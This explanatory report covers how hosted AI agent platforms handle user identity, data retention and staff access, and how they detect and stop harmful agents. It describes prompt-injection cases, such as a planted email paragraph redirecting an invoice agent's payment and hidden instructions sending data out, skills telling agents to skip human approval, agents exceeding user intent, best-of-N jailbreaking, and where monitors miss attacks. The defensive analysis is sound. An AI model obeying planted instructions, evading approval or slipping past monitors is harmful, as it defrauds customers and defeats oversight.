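Suppose a travel company lets 5,000 customers talk to its booking agent, and the company's website sends all their messages to the platform through one account. The operator sees what looks like one very busy user. If one of the customers is a fraudster, the operator can't block that person without blocking the whole company.

AWS's sample record of a tool call lists the caller's account as "anonymous", and the only clue to who made the call is a code in the sign-in token. If the website signs in once for all 5,000 users, they all share that code, so the record doesn't identify which of them made the call.

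Customers can attach their own identifiers to requests. AgentCore accepts a session identifier, which groups the requests in one conversation, and a trace identifier, which marks one request as it passes through several services. A baggage header carries extra values. None of these has to identify a person, and someone who holds ten conversations may appear under ten session identifiers. To connect those conversations, the company needs an identifier that stays the same for each customer, and some model providers' interfaces also have a field for one.

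The identifier needn't reveal who the customer is. The company can run each customer number through a keyed hash, a calculation that always turns the same number into the same string but outsiders can't repeat without the secret key. An ordinary hash of an email address offers less protection, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash them all and look for a match. The operator can report that 400 suspicious requests carry the same string, and the company can look up the customer and close that one account.

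The operator has to trust the company to send accurate identifiers. A fraudulent company could invent a new one for every request, making one person's activity look like that of thousands. Identifiers can still help detect the use of a stolen API key. If the owner's software attaches an identifier to every request, a request with a missing or malformed identifier suggests that somebody else has the key.

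## Limits on what the operator may read

The email with the false bank details passes through the operator's systems, and a copy may stay in the run's trace. The operator's staff may still not be allowed to open it, because most operators promise business customers that they will look at customer data only for a few stated purposes.

Data-protection law reinforces the contract's limits. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the company that decides why and how to use personal data is the controller, and a company that handles the data on its behalf is a processor. The wholesaler is the controller of its suppliers' contact details. The operator is normally its processor and may use those details only on the wholesaler's documented instructions, unless the law requires otherwise. If the operator uses the data for its own purposes, it takes on a controller's duties for that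 use. Operators therefore write abuse monitoring into their terms.

Customers also have secrets that aren't personal data. Anthropic consulted more than 100 companies, and many said that strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports, according to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The companies' own reviewers are cleared to see such material, but a model provider's staff aren't. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models, declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept a copy of the secret questions.

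### Microsoft's terms for models in Foundry

Microsoft publishes an unusually detailed account of who may read which data. Its terms for Foundry, a service for running AI models and agents, were last revised on October 3, 2025, and cover the models that Microsoft hosts itself, including OpenAI's. Those terms and a slightly older description of abuse monitoring set out a series of steps in which most traffic never reaches a person.

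1. Classifiers check every prompt and reply for harmful content and rate how severe it is.
2. Other software looks for patterns in a customer's traffic. Frequent or severe harmful content raises the score, and so do signs of intent, such as repeated attempts to get around the model's safeguards.
3. If either check raises a flag, the system may take a sample of the customer's prompts and replies. By default a language model reviews the sample, and this review stores nothing.
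4. An employee may step in if the automated review isn't confident enough or isn't available.
5. If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Microsoft may suspend customers for severe or repeated abuse.

Microsoft's reviewers can open only text that the system has flagged or linked to a suspicious pattern. They look up individual requests by number, on specially secured computers, after a team manager approves the access. Microsoft keeps the text for human review in a separate store for each customer resource, in the region where the customer set up the service. For services in the European Economic Area, the reviewers also work there.

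The terms don't state how long this store keeps its contents. Lesson (2026) asked about storage in *How can I get a zero data retention agreement*, a thread on Microsoft's help forum. A moderator answered that the period was up to 30 days, though a forum answer is weaker evidence than a contract.

Customers with very sensitive data can apply for modified abuse monitoring, which ends both the storage and the human review. Microsoft accepts applications only from customers who have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme, and it may set stricter conditions for some advanced models. Approved customers can confirm the change in the service's properties, where a "ContentLogging" setting then appears with the value "false".

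Automated review may continue under this arrangement, but only while the prompt or reply is passing through the system. Microsoft concedes that detection may be less accurate without human review. This can harm customers, because Microsoft can restrict an account based on an automated finding that none of its employees has checked against the text. Microsoft may also ask the customer to turn human review back on to reduce the risk of further restrictions.

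Even under modified abuse monitoring, some features, such as the Responses API and the conversation threads of the Assistants API, store message history for use in the next turn. This history stays in the customer's Azure tenant until the customer deletes it. Features in preview may have different rules, and Microsoft's general terms for them allow its employees to review data that has triggered its automated systems.

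This monitoring is meant to catch customers who break Microsoft's code of conduct. The packaging firm's planted paragraph is a polite request to use a new bank account, so the classifiers would probably not flag it. Human reviewers can open only flagged text. That limit protects the wholesaler's correspondence, but it would also keep reviewers from noticing the theft.

### How the terms compare

Zero data retention is an agreement under which the provider doesn't store prompts and outputs after processing them. OpenAI and Anthropic offer it to approved business customers. The table also includes Anthropic's most capable models, which it calls "Covered Models", because they have had stricter rules since June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six, most recently Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The rows for Amazon and Google apply only to these models.

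| Service and date of terms | Storage period | Who may read | Main exceptions | Do stateful agent features qualify for zero data retention? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft-hosted models (October 3, 2025) | Up to 30 days, according to the forum moderator (January 2026) | Authorised employees, flagged text only | Previews may have other rules | No, history stays in the customer's tenant until deleted |
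| OpenAI API (undated, after September 24, 2026) | Up to 30 days by default | No OpenAI staff under zero data retention; staff may read flagged text under "Safety Retention" | Suspected child abuse images; longer storage where the law or protection from harm requires it | No, the agents service keeps data until deleted |
| Anthropic API (undated, November 9, 2026 or later) | 30 days as standard, and at least 30 for Covered Models | A small group of approved reviewers, for example when text is flagged | Flagged text for up to two years, even under zero data retention; legal duties | No, unless the customer hosts the agents and stores the transcripts |
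| Amazon Bedrock, Covered Models (June 9, 2026; model list November 9) | At least 30 days | AWS's terms decide, and the data stays in AWS | Safety investigations; legal duties | AWS's terms decide |
| Google Cloud, Covered Models (same dates) | At least 30 days | Google's terms decide for the version Google manages, Anthropic's for the version Anthropic manages | Safety investigations; legal duties | The same split applies |

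The last two rows follow from Anthropic's *API and data retention*, which identifies the data processor on each cloud. Amazon is the processor on Bedrock, and Anthropic is the processor for Claude in Microsoft Foundry. A Foundry agent that uses both an OpenAI model and Claude therefore falls under two sets of rules, and the tenant administrator has to check each model separately.

Zero data retention also has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child abuse, regardless of the customer's agreement, because US law requires it to report them. It can also withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for particular models, after written notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks. Under its "Safety Retention" rule, OpenAI may then keep and read whatever its classifiers flag. Anthropic's exception is wider because it covers anything its automated safety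 systems flag.

An agent that remembers past runs or works through a long task has to store data between turns. OpenAI's agents service keeps that data until the customer deletes it, even for customers with zero data retention. Anthropic's hosted agent service, Claude Managed Agents, won't run sessions under the company's newest privacy arrangement. A customer who wants the provider to store no text therefore has to run the agent's loop itself and send the provider only model requests. The provider then also can't see the agent's schedules, tools or network traffic.

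### The dispute over 30 days

From June 9, 2026, Anthropic's rule for Covered Models required companies with zero data retention agreements to let Anthropic keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days if they wanted to use Claude Fable 5. The rule led to public argument over what had been a contract detail.

Some attacks can't be detected from a single request, which is a reason to keep the text. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, on a slower pattern, in which someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security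 tools can detect in a later one. Keeping the text also helps identify stolen API keys, because a thief's requests look unusual only when compared with the owner's normal traffic.

Anthropic had seen such attacks on its own service, including those by GTG-1002, which divided up its tasks, and GTG-50029, which used stolen keys for a month. It also had little commercial reason to exaggerate the need for the rule. In a risk report quoted by Axios, it predicted that the rule would be unpopular and "pose real risks to our business success".

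According to Anthropic, customers generally accepted the security argument, but many found the storage unacceptable. A bank that adds a company to the list of those holding its data may have to notify its own customers and rewrite contracts. Stored text can also leak, or a court can demand it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* recounts that after *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, a court made the company keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said that customers with zero data retention were unaffected because it had never kept their data.

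Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models because of the requirement. The GDPR protects personal data and allows a processor to store it on the controller's instructions, so Willing's claim that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR is too strong. For many companies, the obstacle was more likely their own contracts and industry rules.

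Thirty-day retention is a compromise for investigators too. The SesameOp intrusion had lasted several months when Microsoft found it, so a 30-day store would no longer have held the earliest records unless an automated check had flagged the activity at the time.

### Scanning data that the customer keeps

Within three months of the rule, both companies announced ways to look for patterns over time without their staff reading the text. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) presented Private Safety Processing on August 19. The customer's text stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version that keeps the text on OpenAI's machines, encrypted with keys only the customer holds. Automated systems examine related interactions together. If they find signs of misuse, OpenAI's staff learn the type of activity and its severity, while the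 customer gets the full alert and can choose to share the text.

Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can likewise keep the text in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's keys and access log. Automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse and signs of stolen credentials. Alerts go to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their internal applications.

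These designs suit an honest customer whose account has been broken into. The wholesaler's staff know which requests are theirs and can recognise a stranger's faster than anyone at the provider. The designs are less suited to a dishonest customer, because an alert only warns the customer that the activity has been noticed. Under OpenAI's design, the company still receives the alert's category and severity and can suspend the account. But it can't tell from a label whether the customer is breaking into networks or testing them for a client, so it has to rely on what the customer chooses to show. During its temporary arrangement, Anthropic keeps its real-time classifiers and can still enforce its rules, but it can't check stored text. Both companies reduce the risk by offering these arrangements only to customers they have approved.

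An attack spread across keys stolen from several companies is harder to detect, because each company's storage holds only one piece of it. Neither announcement explains how the automated systems would combine the pieces.

The comparison article that reported the ARC Prize Foundation's refusal makes a fair objection to both schemes: even if employees can't see the text, the company's systems may. Software has to decrypt the text to scan it, and the provider writes that software. When the article appeared, neither company had published a detailed design or an independent audit. OpenAI has since released a technical white paper, which answers part of the objection. Customers must still trust that the software processing their data matches the one described in the white paper.

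### Patterns instead of texts

Clio, a tool that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic described in December 2024, uses a model to read conversations and shows staff only descriptions of large groups of them.

1. Claude notes a few features of each conversation, such as its topic and language, and leaves out names and other identifying details.
2. Software turns each short description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups descriptions whose numbers are close together.
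3. Claude writes a title and summary for each group, again without private details. Clio drops any group that comes from too few conversations or accounts.
4. Claude arranges the groups into broader categories that staff can browse, and an automated check removes summaries that might still identify someone.

The clerk's morning run might end up in a group called "Match supplier invoices to orders", along with thousands of runs at other companies. Anthropic's staff would learn that such work is common without seeing the wholesaler's name or the £1,840.

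To measure Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This test shows that Clio sorts conversations well when their topics are fairly clear. It doesn't measure how many attacks Clio would find, and real attackers disguise what they are doing.

In one case, Clio revealed a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. To investigate such abuse, Anthropic lets a small number of authorised staff trace a group of conversations back to the accounts involved, which gives users less privacy than the ordinary version of Clio.

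Clio's minimum group size is its main weakness for security work. A lone attacker with an unusual method forms a group of one, which Clio is designed to hide. Clio is suited to detecting large-scale abuse, such as spam, but would probably miss a careful intruder.

Anthropic has since used Clio for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude that began in February 2025. Researchers at Google proposed a stricter version, Urania, in 2025. Clio relies on a model to leave out private details, and a model can make mistakes. Urania adds random noise to the analysis to achieve differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what the published result can reveal about any one conversation. If *D* and *D′* are two collections that differ in a single conversation, and *M* is the analysis, then for every set *S* of possible results:

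Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

With ε = 1 and a tiny δ, adding the clerk's conversation can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. An observer therefore can't learn much about whether the collection included that conversation. The guarantee protects an attacker's conversation too, so an operator can't use the published results to single out a suspicious account.

### Encrypting data even from the operator

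Every arrangement described so far depends on the operator keeping a promise. Confidential computing tries to enforce the limits with hardware instead. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the software managing the server can't obtain, so an administrator who copies the memory gets unreadable data. The processor can also sign a report of exactly which software it started, a process called attestation. A customer checks this report before sending any secrets.

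*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to agents with a system called Omega. A confidential virtual machine takes about 18 seconds to start, and a server can run only about 500 of them, so Omega puts many agents in one machine and separates them with privilege levels built into AMD's processors. A small monitor runs at the most privileged level, the software that manages the agents runs one level below, and the agents and the language model have the least privilege. The model runs on a graphics processor that also encrypts its data.

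An agent in Omega has no network connection of its own. To call a tool or another agent, it sends a request to the managing software, which checks the request against written rules and adds an entry to an encrypted log that nobody can alter unnoticed. The wholesaler could write a rule that allows a draft payment only if the bank account is on an approved list. That rule would block the draft to the account ending in 7702 without anyone at the operator reading the email.

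The slowdown was moderate. On a set of web tasks, each turn took on average 7% longer than in ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than in containers. Checking a request against the rules took about 40 milliseconds, compared with about 1.7 seconds for the model's response. First-time attestation took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 seconds for the model and 1.6 seconds for the agent, but Omega can reuse most of those results.

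Omega's prototype did not yet include the separation by privilege level or the verified start-up on which the design depends. Bodea and colleagues estimate that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to the running time, so the speed figures are probably sound, but the tests can't show that the separation would hold against a hostile agent. Omega also isn't designed to resist physical attacks on the machine, denial of service or side channels (signs such as timing that reveal secrets).

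The server's operator would still see when the agent runs, how much memory and processing it uses, which outside addresses it contacts and how much data it exchanges with them. The operator could also shut down the whole machine, but could not read the prompts, the values passed to tools or the log, which are the parts of the record that reveal an attack like the one on the clerk's agent. Outside services still receive whatever the agent sends them, so encryption on the operator's server doesn't stop a leak through a permitted tool.

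Omega's rules come from the agent's provider and its user, so they are a poor safeguard when one of them is the attacker and can write rules that allow the fraud. An operator could instead require its own misuse detector inside the encrypted machine, and customers could use attestation to verify which detector was running and that it sent out nothing except an alert. Bodea and colleagues don't propose this, but it would answer the objection that customers can't tell what a provider's scanning software does. If the detector raised a false alarm, only the customer could show the operator the text that proved it wrong.

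## Detecting and stopping harmful agents

An operator can stop a harmful agent when its author publishes it, just before it uses a tool, or after a run. An earlier check can prevent more harm but is based on less evidence. When the clerk publishes the invoice agent, the operator can see that it may draft payments without approval, but not what a supplier will write to it next week.

### Scanning an agent before it goes live

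An agent's settings are the easiest part to scan. Before a maker publishes an agent on Copilot Studio, Microsoft automatically scans it for three departures from the default settings: anyone with the link can use the agent, its connectors run on the maker's credentials, or the whole organisation can open it. The scan only warns the maker. A stricter check, which prevents makers from sharing agents that rely on the maker's credentials, was due to enter public preview on July 24, 2026, according to a Microsoft notice reposted by itelio.

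Many settings are dangerous mainly in combination. Microsoft gives the example of a help-desk agent whose maker connects it to a company database through an MCP server, then turns off sign-in because only colleagues are supposed to use it. Those few choices match more than half of the ten misconfigurations on Microsoft's list. Security staff can search Defender for all ten with ready-made queries, which find problems such as passwords written into an agent's steps or emails whose recipients the model chooses. The queries check agents that already exist, so a dangerous one may have run for weeks before anybody searches.

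An operator could apply similar tests when a user publishes an agent, and hold back only those with the riskiest combinations of settings. The clerk's agent reads email from strangers, uses the clerk's own login and drafts payments without being asked. If it could also write to outside addresses and the clerk shared it with the whole office, someone should review it before it goes live. The same rule would probably have held back the agent that AgentForger built, which ran with approvals switched off.

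Instructions are much harder to scan than settings. The best measurements come from marketplaces for skills, where scanners have to assess plain-language text written by strangers. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 skills for *Context Matters* and found that scanners flagged between 3.8% and 41.9% of them, depending on the scanner and the marketplace. Five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills. Of these, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 33 were flagged by all five.

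Holzbauer and colleagues then took 2,887 cases that two scanners had both flagged and had a model compare each skill with the software project it came from, at a cost of about one cent per skill. Only 15 still looked suspicious. A skill that deletes files, for example, looks alarming by itself but ordinary inside a disk-cleaning project. The result doesn't prove that the other skills are safe, because there is no reliable list of malicious skills to compare against, the reviewers checked only 18 projects by hand, and the comparison left out ClawHub, where Koi had found hundreds of malicious skills. But an operator that blocked every skill flagged by one scanner would turn away many honest authors.

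Another scanning system seems more accurate, though how much more depends on how disputed skills are counted. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), reviewers examined 359 skills that the system had flagged. They judged 131 malicious and 27 harmless, classed 80 as security-testing tools, and left 121 in dispute. The published precision (the share of alarms that are real) is 0.83, but it covers only the malicious and harmless groups. If every disputed skill were harmless, precision would fall to 0.47.

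Scanners' checks may also be too broad. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) looks at instructions that loosen human oversight. Scanners caught 2–28% of these using fixed rules, and 15–46% with a language model's help. About a quarter of their flags were on instructions that tightened oversight. The scanners' model did much better when the researchers asked it specifically about oversight instead of whether a skill was malicious. Its F1 score, which combines the share of cases caught with the share of alarms that are right, was 0.65, against 0.36 for the best scanner. An operator could similarly ask a model several narrow questions about each new agent.

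Skill authors' declarations of the tools their skills use are little help in detecting harmful agents. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that only 770 of 6,061 skills declared any tools, and that nothing compared the declarations with the skills' contents. A hosted platform grants the tools itself, so it can list them without asking the author. It can also check combinations of skills. *SkillProbe* (2026) points out that ClawHub scans skills one at a time and so misses risks that arise only when an agent uses several together. For the same reason, an operator should rescan an agent when somebody connects another agent to it.

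### Checking each tool call

Scanning an agent's definition can't show what the agent will read, so Copilot Studio can have an outside checker review every tool call before it runs. The customer chooses the checker, which may be Microsoft Defender, another company's product or the customer's own software. The check doesn't cover "classic" agents, which don't use a model to plan their steps.

For each proposed call, Microsoft specifies that the checker can receive:

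- the user's message and the recent conversation
- the results of earlier tool calls
- the tool, the values the agent wants to pass to it, and the model's reason for choosing it
- identifiers for the agent, the user, the tenant and the trigger that started the run

The checker returns "allow" or "block", and that decision applies to the whole call, according to Pangea, which offers one of these checkers. In Microsoft's example, an agent is about to email a customer with an unapproved address in the BCC field. The checker can block the email but can't remove the address and let the rest through.

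If the checker doesn't reply within one second, the agent goes ahead by default. An administrator can choose "block" as the response to errors and delays, but the documentation is inconsistent about whether this works for delays. Microsoft's set-up guide describes the setting as covering both, but a note in the same guide says the agent proceeds if there is no decision within one second. Microsoft's developer guide also treats a late reply as "allow", while Pangea's documentation says the administrator's setting applies. Anyone who relies on "block" should test it first. Choosing "block" also means that a failure at the checker's company could stop every agent that depends on the checker.

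Using an outside checker means sharing conversations and tool results with another company. Microsoft warns that this company may process them outside the customer's region.

### Defender's three scenarios

Microsoft describes how Defender would use this check in three attacks.

The first resembles the attack on the clerk. A finance agent starts whenever an email reaches the company's invoice mailbox. It records the payment details, emails a confirmation to the sender, and can search a file of finance policies. An attacker sends what looks like an invoice, with hidden instructions to search for unrelated sensitive information and email it back. Before the search runs, Defender receives the proposed query, the earlier results and the context of the email. Defender blocks the search, so the agent doesn't retrieve the sensitive information.

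In the next scenario, a malicious employee adds instructions to a shared document. An agent that summarises documents reads the instructions, opens a confidential file the employee can't open, and prepares to email its contents to an outside address. Defender blocks the email, so the contents don't leave the company, although the agent has already read the file.

The last scenario involves a public support chatbot that requires no sign-in. An attacker asks it a series of questions to learn which tools and knowledge sources it has. Defender detects the probing and blocks the resulting tool calls.

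Microsoft gives no detection rates for these illustrations. In the first two, the agent also does something clearly outside its job, which makes the attack easier to recognise. The clerk's agent, by contrast, is supposed to draft payments. The checker would receive the planted paragraph and the account number ending in 7702, but it would know the supplier's real account number only if the agent had already looked it up.

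When Defender blocks a call, the agent stops, the user sees a notice and the security team gets an informational alert. Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime* adds that if nobody has connected Defender to Microsoft 365, Defender still blocks calls but the alerts don't appear. At seven in the morning no user is there to see the notice either, so the clerk might learn of the attack only at nine, when the draft is missing.

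### Why most alarms can be false

Harmful runs are presumably rare, so even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. As an illustration, suppose a platform hosts 1,000,000 runs a day, of which 10 are harmful. A detector catches 95% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. If *N* is the number of runs, *h* the number of harmful ones, *c* the share caught and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

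share of alarms that are real = *hc* / (*hc* + (*N* − *h*)*f*)

Now suppose that a second check examines only the flagged runs, and keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones.

| Illustrative stage | Harmful runs | Harmless runs | Share that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the detector | 9.5 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Still flagged after the second check | 8.55 | about 10 | 46% |

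Staff now have about 19 alarms a day to review instead of about 1,010, and nearly half are real. But the system misses an average of 1.45 harmful runs a day, up from 0.5.

The calculation depends on several assumptions. Nobody knows how many runs are harmful, and if there were one a day instead of ten, only about 8% of the final alarms would be real. The second check must also use new evidence, because a similar model reading the same text will tend to repeat the first one's mistakes. If 20% of the false alarms survived the second check instead of 1%, only about 4% of the final alarms would be real, even with ten harmful runs a day.

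The rates may also differ between customers. A company that tests its clients' network security could set off the detector every day, while a florist might never do so. The 95% figure also comes from past attacks, and attackers change their methods.

### How accurate monitors have been

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures for a checker of this kind, the one in Claude Code's auto mode. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a model first gives a quick yes-or-no verdict, leaning towards blocking. The model looks again and reasons step by step only if it flagged the action the first time. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its own staff's agents. It measured misses on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

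In a later test, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the checker missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic never saw some of the attacks, so the gain didn't come only from fixing known examples.

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested written rules instead of a model. They replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a public collection of prompt injection tests in simulated offices, banks and travel agencies. Their five rules required approval before any risky action, such as deleting something, paying someone or sending data out.

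| Monitor | Harmful cases tested | Caught | False alarms on harmless cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, quick verdict only | 52 real actions | 93.4% | 8.5% of actions |
| Anthropic, both steps | The same 52 actions | 83% | 0.4% of actions |
| Anthropic, both steps | 1,000 artificial data thefts | 94.3% | 0.4% of actions |
| Anthropic, after improvements | Apollo Research's attacks | 93% | Not given |
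| Kekatos and colleagues' rules | 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o | 70.1% | 29.3% of runs |

Anthropic's second step cut false alarms by a factor of about 20 but let more than twice as many harmful actions through. The 83% figure is based on 52 cases, so the true figure could plausibly be between about 70% and 90%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. That mistake may be more common on a hosted platform, where a scheduled run has no user present and the author's instructions are the only evidence of what anyone wanted.

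The checker also sees less than Defender does. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and all tool results so that neither the agent nor an outsider's text can influence the checker's verdict. A separate scan looks for planted instructions in the tool results. In Anthropic's tests, including the removed text made the checker worse at spotting agents that overstepped. But without it, the checker can't tell where a value came from, which is the main question about the account number in the clerk's draft payment.

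The 0.4% false alarm rate applies to each action, so longer runs are more likely to contain a false alarm. If errors are independent, about one in ten harmless 25-action runs would contain at least one (1 − 0.996²⁵ ≈ 9.5%). For comparison, the payroll company Gusto found that about 10% of its auto mode sessions included a blocked action, though some of those blocks were presumably correct.

The rules that Kekatos and colleagues tested did much worse on harmless runs, largely because AgentDojo's recordings don't include approvals. The rules therefore flagged every action of a risky type, whether or not anyone had approved it. A rate of 29.3% would mean about 293,000 false alarms a day on the illustrative platform. A platform that logs each approval could apply the same rules with far fewer false alarms.

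The timing results help an operator decide when to check. In 52.4% of the successful attacks, a rule fired before the harmful step, typically one tool call earlier. In another 17.7%, it fired at the harmful step. An operator that waited until the end of the run to check would have been too late in all of these cases.

Reviews after a run can still reveal patterns and help limit the damage. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI reviewed its own staff's coding agents this way. In five months, the review system covered tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. No real run triggered the highest alert level. The system flagged every case that employees had reported separately, which is encouraging but provides little evidence about cases that both missed.

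### What counts as abnormal

An operator can detect misuse without knowing the attack in advance by learning what is normal and flagging departures. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) does this for each person, device and service on a network. It flags unusual volumes and anything new, such as a destination that a service has never contacted. For volumes it uses the z-score, (*x* − *μ*)/*σ*, which measures how many standard deviations (*σ*) today's number *x* is from the average *μ*. If the clerk's agent normally reads four emails a morning, with a standard deviation of two, a morning with 40 has a z-score of 18.

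A month-end morning with 12 invoices has a z-score of 4, which is also very unusual but harmless. The planted email wouldn't change the volume. The monitor would catch it only by tracking bank accounts and flagging new ones, which would also flag every new supplier.

The order of an agent's steps also varies. In an example from *TraceAegis* (2025), an agent guiding a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort may properly consult either orthopedics or psychiatry first. The system therefore learns short sequences of tool calls that stay the same across past runs, instead of expecting one fixed order.

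Differences between agents are even greater. In the AgentDojo recordings, the rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks on banking agents but also flagged 79.2% of their harmless runs, because those agents are meant to move money. For travel agents, the rules caught 16.5% of successful attacks and flagged 11.1% of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that no single threshold suits every kind of work. An operator with thousands of customers can't write separate rules for each agent by hand, and a new agent has no history to learn from.

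The operator can compare a new agent with other agents that do similar work. A new invoice agent that contacts five outside addresses would stand out among a thousand invoice agents that contact none. This comparison also helps detect an agent that has done harm since its first run, because comparing it only with its own history would make the harm look normal.

A model can also judge whether each tool call serves the purpose that the agent's author stated in its instructions. This works well for the finance agent in Microsoft's first scenario, whose instructions cover only invoices and basic finance questions. It is less effective when the instructions are as vague as "help the finance team", and impossible when an agent has no instructions, which Microsoft lists as a misconfiguration. A fraudster may also write instructions that misstate the agent's purpose.

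### Long runs and linked accounts

A long run may contain hundreds of tool calls, and a reviewer with a thousand alarms can't read them all. A model can summarize each run, but it should work from the logged tool calls rather than the agent's own account. For example, a clerk's agent might report that it "drafted £1,840 for the packaging firm". A summary based on the log could add that the agent had never used that bank account before. Each statement in the summary should link to the log entry it came from, so that the reviewer can check the original before suspending anyone.

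To find an attack spread over several accounts, the operator can compare payment cards, network addresses, sign-up times, API keys and the outside servers that agents contact. Much of this requires no access to customers' prompts.

On a large platform, sharing a single feature with a known attacker is weak evidence against an account. Suppose one account in 10,000 shares a feature with the attacker by chance. Among a million accounts, about 100 innocent ones will match. If a second feature is equally rare and unrelated to the first, the expected number of innocent accounts that match on both is 0.01. In practice, the features are often related. Colleagues share an office network and a company card, and a consultant may build nearly identical agents for a dozen clients. The operator should therefore give more weight to links that are hard to explain innocently, such as the same fraudulent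 bank account in several agents' instructions.

Linking accounts can also reduce the operator's work. Koi traced nearly all the malicious skills it found on ClawHub to one campaign, so an operator who recognised the common source would have had to make one decision instead of hundreds.

### Choosing a response

| Response | What it stops | What else it may interrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Block one tool call | That action | The rest of the run, on some platforms |
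| Require approval | Unattended changes | Scheduled runs, which have to wait for a person |
| Revoke a connector's token | All use of that connection | Other agents that share it |
| Suspend the agent | All its runs | The work of everyone who uses it |
| Suspend the account | All the author's or tenant's agents | Unrelated work |

Platforms respond differently to a blocked call. Copilot Studio stops the agent. Claude Code gives the agent the reason for the block and lets it try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code passes the decision to a person, or ends the run if nobody is there. Anthropic chose this design so that the agent would normally need only one retry after a false alarm.

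Suspending an agent doesn't always end an attack. If the attacker has copied a token, as in the Copilot Studio phishing demonstration, the copy keeps working until someone revokes the token. In the clerk's case, the token belongs to the clerk's own account, so revoking it may also interrupt the clerk's other agents.

Copilot Studio lets administrators quarantine an agent while they review it. On any platform, the operator should keep the agent's definition and traces, because investigators need them to find out what the agent did.

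The operator also has to notify the tenant promptly, since it can't undo changes in outside services. Only the wholesaler can delete the false draft or call the packaging firm. The notice should go to the tenant administrator as well as the agent's author, who may be the attacker. It should list the affected connectors and the agent's actions, with times, so that the tenant's staff can find those actions in the outside services' logs.

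### Microsoft's October 2026 plan

On October 19, 2026, Microsoft announced more gradual responses, which it will add to its Microsoft 365 E7 plan and its Project Perception security system. In *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026), the company compares agents to employees who already have access to its customers' systems. *Microsoft Targets Rogue AI Agents With Dynamic Permissions, Risk Scoring* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that agents would get access for each task instead of permanently, and that this access would become more restricted as an agent's risk rose. According to *Microsoft Extends Security Oversight to Workplace AI Agents* (EconoTimes, 2026), Microsoft would reassess each agent as it worked, while "Guardian Agents" supervised its activity.

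Microsoft's system could stop a risky agent from making changes, require a person to step in, or shut the agent down (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents*). Microsoft was already developing a Purview risk score for agents, based on their activity, according to a roadmap entry it updated in June (Microsoft, 2026).

Granting access separately for each task would help the clerk even without an accurate score. The invoice agent needs to read the mailbox and create drafts for only a few minutes each morning. If it lost that access when the run ended, a colleague couldn't use the agent in the afternoon to draft a payment. The platform would have to identify the task correctly, which is easier for a fixed morning run than for an open-ended request in Slack.

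The score has the same base-rate problem as any other detector. If harmful agents are rare, most agents with a high score will be harmless. Microsoft's gradual responses suit that uncertainty, because a doubtful score can be enough reason to ask a person to approve a payment, but not to shut the agent down.

### The cost of stopping the wrong agent

If the operator wrongly suspends the invoice agent, the clerk has to process invoices by hand, and some suppliers may get paid late. If the operator wrongly suspends a public support chatbot, thousands of customers may lose service at once. These mistakes harm people who did nothing wrong, often repeatedly, because the same unusual but honest work keeps setting off the same detector.

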